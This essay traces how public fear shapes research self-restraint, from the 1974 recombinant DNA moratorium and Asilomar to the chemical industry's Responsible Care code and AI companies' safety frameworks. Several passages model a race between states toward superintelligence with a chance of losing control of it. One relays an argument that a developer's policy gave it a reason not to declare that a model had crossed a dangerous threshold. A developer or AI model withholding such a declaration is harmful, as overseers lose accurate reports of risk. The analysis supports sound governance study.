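# How public fear shapes the limits scientists set on their own research

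## Research norms, public fear and what it means for a norm to hold

Scientists who work on a new technology sometimes agree to pause, restrict or conceal part of their own research, often while news reports, political campaigns or novels are alarming the public about it. Only some of these limits last. In July 1974, eleven scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). Berg (1995) later wrote that everyone complied and that the pause gave time for a conference to weigh the risks. In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a safety policy that required it to pause training more powerful models if its precautions fell behind. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026, and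 the new edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises delays only under conditions that depend on what its competitors do.

### The terms

Much of the theory of norms comes from the study of international relations. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) uses that field's usual definition of a norm as a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm differs from a habit or a calculation because it carries a sense of "ought", so a laboratory that skips an experiment because it costs too much is not following a norm.

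A self-restraint norm is a limit on research that researchers or their institutions set for themselves, whether or not a funder or a law later backs it. One form is a moratorium, an agreed pause on a defined class of research, usually until someone has assessed the risks or written rules. The signers of the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments wanted it to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate methods for stopping the molecules from spreading. Other self-restraint norms limit publication. Time's *Doomsday*, a magazine report on the recombinant DNA dispute, recalled that in 1939 a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany would not get it. The physicists did not seek to halt experiments, which may be why the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,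 1973-1980* calls the 1974 pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, while *Doomsday* treats the 1939 request as a precedent.

A fear narrative is a widely shared story, factual or fictional, of how a technology could cause great harm. The word "fear" does not imply that the story is false. According to the National Library of Medicine, science fiction such as Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, a novel about a deadly microbe, fed public fears of recombinant DNA. But scientists also warned of harm. The bacterium they used, *E. coli*, commonly lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, so new DNA put into it might spread through human, animal or plant populations with unpredictable effects. They called this a "potential rather than demonstrated risk", a qualification that retellings tend to omit. An expert's hazard scenario and a popular fear narrative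 can therefore be hard to tell apart, and a historian who finds "public fear" in the newspapers may be reading a secondhand version of the scientists' own warning.

Enforcement is whatever penalizes people for breaking a norm, whether loss of funds, refusal to publish, legal liability, loss of reputation or a statute. A norm can acquire enforcement in stages. In 1974 the signers had only the opinion of their colleagues to back them. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to set up a committee to devise guidelines. The NIH issued guidelines in July 1976, and because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, it could punish a breach by withholding money.

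In AI, norms have moved from company policy into law without a funder in between. A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the post announcing its rewritten framework, Anthropic (2026) credits these voluntary documents with informing laws in California and New York and a code of practice in the European Union. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that California's law now requires large developers to publish a framework, which they can still change as long as they publish the new text and a justification within thirty days of any material change.

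Many norms are never backed by a funder or a law, so compliance with them depends on reputation. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, points out that computing's professional societies have no power to punish members meaningfully for violating their ethics codes.

### Four outcomes and a test for each

A norm is **holding** if most of the people it binds follow it and still regard breaking it as a violation. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann require both conditions. Compliance figures alone can mislead, because a violation need not weaken a norm. When a state that has tortured prisoners pleads a special exception and other states condemn it, the ban on torture may become stronger. For research norms, the relevant evidence is how journals, funders and colleagues responded when somebody ran the forbidden experiment.

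The test is too easy to pass if nobody wanted to cross the line. In 1974 several groups did want to, and were already planning experiments with the new technique. Anthropic, by contrast, restructured its policy "before we reach these higher levels" of capability, where the safeguards would have been hardest to provide, so there is no record of whether the pledge would have held there. Scholars also disagree about what to measure. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review chapter, lists legal standing, compliance and the degree of agreement with the norm, and reports that studies using different measures have often reached competing conclusions.

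**Relaxation on evidence** is the loosening of a norm because new findings show that the hazard is smaller than people thought. The change must come after a finding that outsiders can examine, and it must go no further than that finding supports. According to the National Library of Medicine, the NIH guidelines contained a provision for amendment, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal. But "experience" is ambiguous here. Years without an accident under strict containment are weaker evidence about what would happen without containment than an experiment designed to find out.

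**Decay** is the weakening of a norm without evidence that the hazard has shrunk. The written rule may loosen, or people may break it without reproach. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, an early sign is constant argument over whether the norm is right at all, which tends to weaken it. They trace a shift to this kind of argument in the disputes over the ban on whaling. Arguments over whether a norm covers a particular case are ordinary and often make it more precise, as they did for the international "responsibility to protect" populations.

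Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge was decay by this test. The company cited ambiguous evidence of risk, an anti-regulatory political climate and requirements that a single firm could hardly meet. It did not claim that the hazard had shrunk, and it wrote that it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risks from its models were low. "Decay" here describes the reason for the change and leaves open whether the change was wise.

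**Capture** is the shaping of a norm or its enforcement to serve the parties it is meant to restrain. The standard definition, from Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), is demanding. Regulation must turn consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Carpenter and Moss complain that most people who allege capture never make a rigorous causal case. The economist George Stigler held a much broader view, cited in the law paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

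Self-restraint norms make the problem harder because the restrained parties write the rules from the start, so their authorship proves nothing. A workable test requires both that changes to the norm repeatedly favour those parties and go against its original stated purpose, and that the record shows the parties working to bring this about. The stated purpose stands in for the public interest, which Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, calls hard to define; he suggests statutes as one measure. Green gives an example that comes close to meeting the test. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on a European Commission expert group on AI, where his task was to develop "red lines" that no application should cross. Industry representatives, who dominated the group, had them removed. This is one member's testimony about one episode, so it shows intent and action but not yet a repeated pattern.

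Relaxation, decay and capture can look the same from outside, because in each case a rule gets looser. People who loosen a rule rarely call it decay, and they can nearly always say they have learned something. This is why observers split over Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were also uneasy at first but concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not have kept.

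Better documentation helps only partly. Zhu distinguishes a justification, which explains why a framework changed, from an enumeration, which lists what changed, and argues that outsiders need the list before they can audit anything. Even a complete list doesn't show whether the hazard shrank. The norm can also make the evidence less reliable. Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because the declaration would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. One useful check is whether a rule ever tightens in response to alarming findings. If it only loosens in response to reassuring ones, evidence probably isn't driving the changes.

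### Three views of what fear does

On one view, fear prompts restraint that scientists would not otherwise accept. Berg's recollection supports this view. He says the moratorium was "universally observed" despite "widespread consternation" among scientists about the restrictions and whether the concerns were valid. But Berg organised the pause and had every reason to remember it as a success. The National Library of Medicine also uses the words "universally observed", so it may be repeating his account rather than confirming it. It is also unclear whose fear mattered. The National Library of Medicine traces Berg's first doubts to a colleague, Robert Pollack, who worried that tumour genes might get into gut bacteria. Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. His fear was for his own laboratory, and it came before any public alarm over the 1974 letter.

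Critics of alarm hold that it distorts rules towards vivid but unlikely harms. *Brainrot* (2026) applies this criticism to AI, arguing that policy overlooks addiction and the loss of skills. It draws on the political scientist Deborah Stone, who holds that defining a problem is itself a political act that steers attention. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from a perceived technological threat may expose the public to capture, which is subtler and lasts longer. To establish distortion, though, critics have to show that the vivid harm crowded out a more likely one. It isn't enough to show that a feared harm never occurred, since the signers of the 1974 letter said openly that they were acting without data.

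A more suspicious reading is that fear gives scientists a reason to claim authority before outsiders do. This is called pre-emption, which means adopting a limit to avoid a stricter one imposed from outside. Green, relying on an earlier history, argues that calls for more public participation in genetic engineering frightened biologists into organising the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and participants recast the remaining issues as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss. Green sees technology companies using ethics principles in the same way.

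This account is also a problem for critics of alarm, because the organisers left out the most frightening uses. Nor does it easily explain why the signers of 1974 asked a government agency to write guidelines. A defender can reply that the agency funded the biologists and that they were already used to its committees. That is true, but it makes the account harder to refute.

The three views can all be partly right about one case, but they differ on the timing and burden of the limits. If fear forces restraint, the limits should follow public alarm and hurt the scientists. If fear distorts the limits, they should be strictest for the most vivid harms rather than the most likely ones. If scientists are protecting their authority, the limits should appear shortly before outside rules would have, and should leave decisions with scientists.

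### Questions and evidence

Four questions, put to each later case, help to separate these views.

1. Who raised the alarm first? Public fear cannot have started a norm that scientists were already drafting, though it may have hurried or hardened it.
2. What did the fear change: the timing of the norm, its strictness, its agenda, or who decides?
3. What enforced the norm? Compliance without any penalty suggests conviction, or else that the norm cost little.
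4. Why did the norm later change? The answer decides between relaxation, decay and capture.

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Theory suggests possible mechanisms and what to expect from them, but it cannot establish that a mechanism operated in a given case. Archives are the best evidence for the order of events because letters and drafts are dated. Memoirs add motives, as the writers wish to remember them. Long-run records of rules and accidents show when a norm loosened and what followed, but seldom what would have followed under the stricter rule. Comparing cases can show that an explanation fits only recombinant DNA, but there are few cases, and the technologies differ in many ways besides the fear they aroused.

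Surveys and experiments can establish that a film or a news story shifts attitudes. But most members of the public never write a research rule, so these studies do not show what influences the committees that do. Interviews with the people who write the rules give more direct evidence, but they rely on what those people notice and will admit about their own influences.

Audits of company documents can establish what a firm promised and when the wording changed, but not whether anyone obeyed it. Sometimes auditors cannot verify even the changes. Zhu found that the changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the changes it reports.

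## Theories of why scientists restrain themselves and why restraint weakens

Scientists may give up an experiment because they think it is dangerous. A more self-interested motive is pre-emption, the wish to head off a stricter rule from outside. If that is the motive, restraint should weaken when the threat of outside rules fades, even if the hazard has not changed.

### Restraint to head off a law

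Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that pollute and consumers who might press for a law to stop them. Campaigning takes effort, so consumers do it only if a law would improve matters enough to justify that effort. If firms voluntarily clean up a little, consumers have less to gain from a law and may not campaign. The firms deter consumers from political action by making them better off, whereas a company normally deters a competitor from entering its market by worsening the competitor's prospects.

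The arithmetic is easiest to see in an invented case. Suppose a laboratory can give up a class of experiments at a cost of c, and that an outside law would cost it L. The law passes with probability p if the laboratory carries on and with the lower probability q if it holds back. Carrying on has an expected cost of pL. Holding back costs c + qL. So restraint pays when

c < (p − q)L

Suppose a laboratory gives up c = 2 by restraining itself and risks a loss of L = 10, both in the same arbitrary unit. While the public is alarmed, the probability of that loss, p, is 0.4, and restraint lowers it to 0.1. The laboratory holds back because giving up 2 reduces its expected loss by 3. Some years later, when newspapers have stopped covering the issue, p is 0.15 and restraint lowers it only to 0.05. Giving up 2 would now reduce the expected loss by only 1, so the laboratory resumes the experiments,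 although they are as dangerous as before.

The hazard doesn't appear in the inequality, so it matters only if it changes the probability of a law or the law's severity. A norm that rests only on this calculation will weaken when people stop worrying, and it may survive good evidence of safety if they keep worrying. A more severe law can make up for weaker public fear. If the law would shut the laboratory, a loss of 30, then reducing the law's probability by 0.1 is again worth 3.

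There is some evidence that the threat of regulation encourages self-restraint, and that self-restraint reduces demand for regulation. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew. However, they measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, and conservationists may also push firms to behave better by means other than regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

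These studies are about companies and pollution. Scientists have other motives, and the model fits some of them poorly. For example, c may have been negative for Berg, who feared for his own staff.

### Why each laboratory would rather the others complied

A legislature usually regulates a whole field, so heading off a law benefits everyone in it, including those who did nothing, which creates a free-rider problem. Lenox (2004) similarly argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the industry rather than on the firm responsible.

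In a version of the invented case with five laboratories, each one's restraint contributes a fifth of the reduction in the law's probability. If all five comply, each lowers its expected loss by 3 and gives up 2. But one laboratory's compliance lowers its own expected loss by only 0.6, and it still gives up 2. The table shows one laboratory's net gain compared with a field in which nobody complies.

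| | The other four comply | None of the others complies |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 1 | −1.4 |
| It does not comply | 2.4 | 0 |

A laboratory gains 1.4 by breaking the norm, whatever the others do. All five reason this way, so each ends up with 0 instead of the 1 it would get if they all kept the norm. A penalty above 1.4 removes the incentive to break it. If colleagues or inspectors catch only half the violations, the penalty has to exceed 2.8.

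Whether a norm lasts also depends on who enforces the penalty. Once alarm has faded to the lower figures, each laboratory gains 1 and loses 2 from full compliance, so at their next meeting the laboratories would probably drop a penalty they ran themselves. A funder or a regulator has no such reason to drop it. Outside enforcement can therefore keep a norm in place after the alarm has gone, which may be good or bad.

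The problem can be less severe in two cases. A laboratory that supplied more than two-thirds of the reduction by itself would comply even if nobody else did. And if the legislature relents only when the whole field complies, rather than by an equal fifth for each laboratory, any defection forfeits the full 3, so each laboratory does better by complying as long as it trusts the other four to comply. The experiments on voters and officials found a stronger effect at full membership, which suggests that reality lies somewhere between equal fifths and all-or-nothing. A small field whose members trust each other might manage without sanctions, but a large or distrustful one probably wouldn't.

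### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

Public fear lay behind the American chemical industry's code of conduct, Responsible Care. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the code in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that the public mostly did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for careless ones. Jennifer Nash, writing on trade-association codes, finds that associations have regulated their members in this way only in industries that citizens and government think untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

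Responsible Care listed over 100 management practices but set no emissions targets. A firm could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no companies in the programme's first years.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether an industry could regulate itself without formal penalties. Some scholars thought it might, since chief executives could privately shame firms that lagged behind, firms could absorb new values and engineers could share methods. Others expected firms to join to improve their reputation and then do little.

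For the test, King and Lenox used the federal government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated each plant's expected emissions for the year from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions departed from the estimate. They then compared the association's members (130 firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996) with other chemical firms.

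Members started out dirtier than their sectors and improved more slowly. The difference in yearly improvement was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation across firms. Compared with the years before 1990, the annual rate at which firms cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period, so the code would have looked successful to anyone who studied only its members.

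King and Lenox are more confident that the code did not help than that it did harm. When they compared each firm with its own record, the difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were.

Later work is less favorable to self-regulation on pollution and more favorable on safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firm that join. They estimate that membership in the self-regulation program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial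 accidents*, found that membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%, though a different statistical method put the reduction at only 0.66 per 100 plants.

One possible reading is that a code written in response to the Bhopal disaster reduced the kind of accident people feared but not less dramatic harm. Another is that firms had their own reasons to prevent accidents, which wreck their plants. The published results don't settle which is right.

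The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required outside certification from 2005, but the results are discouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. If a code sets no emission levels, a firm may pass its audit without reducing emissions. Insiders also still decide the penalty, since the council says that a company that fails its audit obligations goes before the council's own governance process.

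King and Lenox wanted "informed outsiders" who could punish as well as audit. They pointed to the nuclear power industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King still held this view in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he writes that effective programmes get their force from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation. The nuclear comparison is suggestive at best, because that industry had fewer firms and less competition. But a research funder that can withdraw grants looks more like the nuclear regulator than like the chemical association.

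King and Lenox also suggest why a fear-driven code is especially prone to this failure. Fishermen who overfish deplete the fish they depend on, but a chemical company that pollutes suffers mainly through damage to the industry's reputation, which a trade association can repair without reducing pollution. In the inequality, an advertising campaign that lowers p has the same effect as restraint and may cost less.

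### A moratorium between rival states

So far, the public has feared the technology, while the people under restraint have feared only the law. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states that fear the technology itself and are deciding whether to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Critics of a moratorium say that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues argue that this stops being true once states consider losing control of such a system bad enough. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

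A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so with W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If either side builds a system and loses control of it, both states suffer a cost of C, which can be larger than 1. Each state picks a safety level s, either 1 (pause) or 0.85 (race), and the winner's level is the chance that things go safely. The expected payoff of state i against rival j is

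P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

Racing raises a state's chance of winning. By how much depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

In the paper's most hostile setting, where W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two evenly matched states that both pause each have an even chance of winning and expect 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time and expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 when C is below about 1.6. Both states therefore race below that point. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each state does best by matching its rival, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever its rival does. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range of C in which the leader pauses and the laggard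 races to catch up.

Lower stakes make restraint easier. Cutting the stakes, W, to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling σ has about the same effect, because a sprint is less tempting when neither side can be confident of winning.

The results depend heavily on several assumptions. The 15% risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. If the risk were 5% and everything else stayed the same, the first threshold would rise to about 2.9. In the model, the states choose once and never revise their choices, and it leaves out whether either could verify that the other had stopped. The formulas also define a "pause" oddly, since it removes all danger but still ends with one state winning.

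The formula does not count delay as a harm, so two pausing states always do better than two racing ones, even when C is zero. An exaggerated fear that both states share therefore does them no harm in the model, whereas a real moratorium would postpone any medicine or wealth the technology might have brought. If both states put C at 5 and then learn that it is 1, each has a reason to break the pause, and the resulting race leaves both worse off than the pause did.

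Unequal fear is harder on the more frightened state and does little to bring about a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas allow a rough answer if each state knows what the other believes. If two states are evenly matched and one puts C at 5 and the other at 1, the calmer state races. The frightened one would have kept a mutual pause, but it races too because its C is below 8.9, the level above which it would pause alone. If it puts C at 10 instead, it pauses alone, its rival wins 82% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe drops only from 15% to about 12%.

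Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite opinion polls, the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, the October 2023 American executive order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This evidence shows that concern spread and governments responded, but it doesn't measure C for any state. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

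### Where alarm comes from and what it leaves behind

The models assume public alarm without explaining it. Four social science theories address how that alarm grows and fades, and what happens to the rules it produces.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why accidents that experts consider minor can have enormous consequences. In their account, signals about an event pass through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, activists and public agencies, which strengthen or weaken them. Each station passes on some of what it hears and attaches values to it, and people act on the result. Their actions have secondary effects, including new regulation and suspicion of other technologies. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, yet it brought stricter rules for the whole nuclear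 industry and may have raised concern about genetic engineering. Signals can also fade, as they did for indoor radon and smoking.

This theory predicts that a norm prompted by public alarm will depend more on how strongly an event signals danger than on the number of casualties, and that it will spread to neighbouring fields. It also predicts that alarm will affect the norm's technical details. Fear can influence a rule even when experts have assessed the risk. In 1984, when the public was worried about food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency focused its assessment of the fumigant ethylene dibromide on exposure through those two sources, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source.

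The theory is hard to refute because almost any outcome counts as either amplification or attenuation. Its authors called it a "fledgling conceptual framework", and 24 years later Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, was still calling it a conceptual framework. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* adds that it has never been clear whether the coverage or the danger itself is being amplified.

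*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how public alarm fades. Downs held that American public attention seldom stays on one domestic problem for long, even a crucial one. A problem suddenly becomes prominent, then fades from view "though still largely unresolved". He divided the cycle into five stages: a period before the public notices, alarmed discovery mixed with enthusiasm, a growing sense of the sacrifices progress would require, gradual loss of interest, and an aftermath. By this account, a norm adopted during alarmed discovery should come under strain when the sacrifices it requires become clear, and weaken as interest fades. Downs's cycle thus offers a reason for the fall from p = 0.4 to p = 0.15.

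But organisational activity doesn't necessarily rise and fall with public concern. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that it peaks either at the same time as public concern or just after it. A committee set up during that period with a budget and staff can go on enforcing a rule that most people have forgotten.

In 1998 Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, two scholars of international relations, described a more hopeful sequence called the norm life cycle. Campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", first persuade a few states to adopt a standard. Once enough states have adopted it, usually at least a third, others follow in a cascade, largely to be seen as respectable. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Public alarm helps in the first stage by giving campaigners an audience. To last, the norm must then reach the final stage before campaigners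 lose that audience, because scientists who find an experiment unthinkable no longer weigh c against anything. The record of Responsible Care is discouraging. Its code was full of new values, but six years of meetings and workshops did not make its members cut pollution faster than outsiders, though six years may be too short for values to change.

On Stigler's broad view of regulatory capture, established laboratories would gradually bend a research norm to suit themselves, for instance by requiring expensive containment rooms that they already own and newcomers can't afford. Such a norm might grow stricter and last for decades, so its survival alone doesn't show that it has escaped capture. Under Responsible Care, the chemical industry wrote a code without emission targets, and its members went on to pollute more than comparable firms. Anyone who accepts Stigler's view could call this capture.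 Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard that requires proof of intent, and King and Lenox leave open whether firms that adopted the code only in form were deceiving the public or merely naive. The fall in accidents makes capture even harder to establish, because the public benefited too.

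## Archives and memoirs: how the recombinant DNA guidelines were drafted, 1971 to 1975

Letters, minutes and tape recordings show that molecular biologists warned one another about recombinant DNA for two years before they published any warning, and for three before they called a press conference. Theories of self-restraint, by contrast, often start with a frightened public. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest account based on those records, and it also draws on interviews with participants in 1989 and 1990. Fredrickson was hardly neutral, since he ran the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for establishing its guidelines.

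### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg wanted to know whether the virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz wondered whether bacteria would copy the virus's DNA. That June she described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. On 28 June her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumour-virus genes into "a bug that grows in your gut".

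Scientists feared that laboratory workers might swallow bacteria carrying genes from the virus SV40, because they often drew cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug in the way. If the bacteria settled in the gut and the viral genes became active there, the worker might develop cancer, and the bacteria might spread to other people. Nobody knew whether this could happen, but SV40 had already contaminated polio vaccine given to several million people, apparently without raising cancer rates.

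Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and that autumn put off the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*. Sources disagree about whether he had ever planned to put the hybrids into bacteria deliberately. According to the National Library of Medicine, he had not. But Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who helped to organise the later conference, called this "the next logical step" in a 1975 article. Grace (2015) quotes it in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of what the episode might teach people preparing for the risks of AI. Singer was writing within four years of the event, so hers is probably the better evidence.

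Another early attempt at restraint was less successful. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, studied hybrids of SV40 and viruses that cause respiratory infections. He wanted anyone who received his samples to acknowledge the hazards and take precautions. In August 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of Cold Spring Harbor, complained that Lewis had not shared the samples and listed ways to force him to. The NIH eventually adopted Lewis's idea of a signed agreement, but Fredrickson reports that a number of researchers broke it.

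Berg, meanwhile, organised a conference on tumour viruses, held in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 100 scientists attended, and the organisers made no effort to invite the press. The experts found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA, but they record an argument about tolerable risk. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small price for controlling cancer. Watson answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

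The technique soon became much easier. Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford used an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it will join. They combined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Time credits Cohen with the talk, but Singer, who co-chaired the meeting, remembered Boyer giving it.

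Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study, and by a smaller majority to publish their request. The Academy put Berg in charge. By then scientists were telephoning him for materials to use in what he called "some kind of horror experiment", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine article on Berg. When he asked the callers about the dangers, he found they hadn't considered them. Without telling Berg, a student in his laboratory worked with Boyer and Cohen to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, treats the experiments of Berg's students as catalysts of both fear and excitement.

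Berg and six others met in April 1974 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Berg recalled the microbiologist Norton Zinder saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In their letter, released on 18 July, they asked scientists to defer two kinds of work: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They recommended only careful thought for experiments with ordinary animal DNA. Grace reports that the signers kept the list short partly so that colleagues would accept it.

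Surviving papers show that people other than the signers shaped the letter. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, did not want it to look like private correspondence, and the Academy's reviewers turned what had read as self-sacrifice by the signers into an appeal to all scientists. According to an early history by John Lear, Cohen feared that a committee without plasmid experts would single out his field, and he threatened to write a rival letter. Berg then invited him to sign.

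Grace accepts that everyone obeyed the moratorium, but relies on Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) and a 2004 article in which Berg reused their sentence on the subject. The archives contain individual examples of compliance. In August 1974 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss sent out a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments he had already begun. In France a government research agency imposed a similar moratorium when it reviewed grants, so French scientists had a financial as well as a moral reason to comply. Neither Fredrickson nor Grace reports a violation, which supports Berg, although the pause lasted only seven months and covered only some experiments.

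### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, most of them American, returned to Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Berg had drawn up the final invitation list himself. Three working groups were supposed to bring proposals for resuming the research safely.

Richard Novick's group on plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria had worked since November and produced a long scheme for classifying experiments by hazard. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which of its members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

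The animal-virus group had misunderstood the timetable and wrote its report the night before the conference opened. All but one of its members thought existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments. Andrew Lewis dissented on a separate page, asking that nobody start work until safer carriers for the genes were available. A day later the group agreed to endorse both safer carriers and safer laboratories.

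Donald Brown's group dealt with DNA from animals and other complex organisms. It feared that a transplanted gene might make a bacterium produce a toxin, cause disease more easily or live in new places, or that the DNA might enter plant or animal cells. It put all "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert random fragments of an organism's whole DNA, in the highest hazard class. This dismayed many researchers, because few laboratories had the required facilities. Fredrickson calls the group's matching of hazards to precautions arbitrary, and notes that only the forbidden experiments could have supplied the missing knowledge.

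The precautions were of two types. Physical containment puts barriers around an organism. According to the National Library of Medicine, the measures in the NIH's 1976 guidelines ranged from standard laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers. Biological containment weakens the organism so that it dies if it escapes. For one grade of *E. coli*, the NIH expected only about one bacterium in 100 million to survive outside the laboratory. At Asilomar, the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner championed biological containment, and specialists in bacterial viruses stayed up late designing a safer carrier.

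Biological containment was attractive because it would let researchers resume work without relying entirely on scarce high-security laboratories. At first, though, it seems to have been less effective than promised. Grace reports that the crippled *E. coli* of the period was hardier than scientists believed.

On Wednesday evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, who had asked Berg for a chance to address the meeting, said an accident that hurt someone could have legal consequences, including claims for negligence and strict liability. A strict liability claim can succeed even against a careful laboratory. He added that the Secretary of Labor might have final authority over the scientists' rules. Alexander Capron told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision" for which they were not competent. Berg later recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God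 into the audience".

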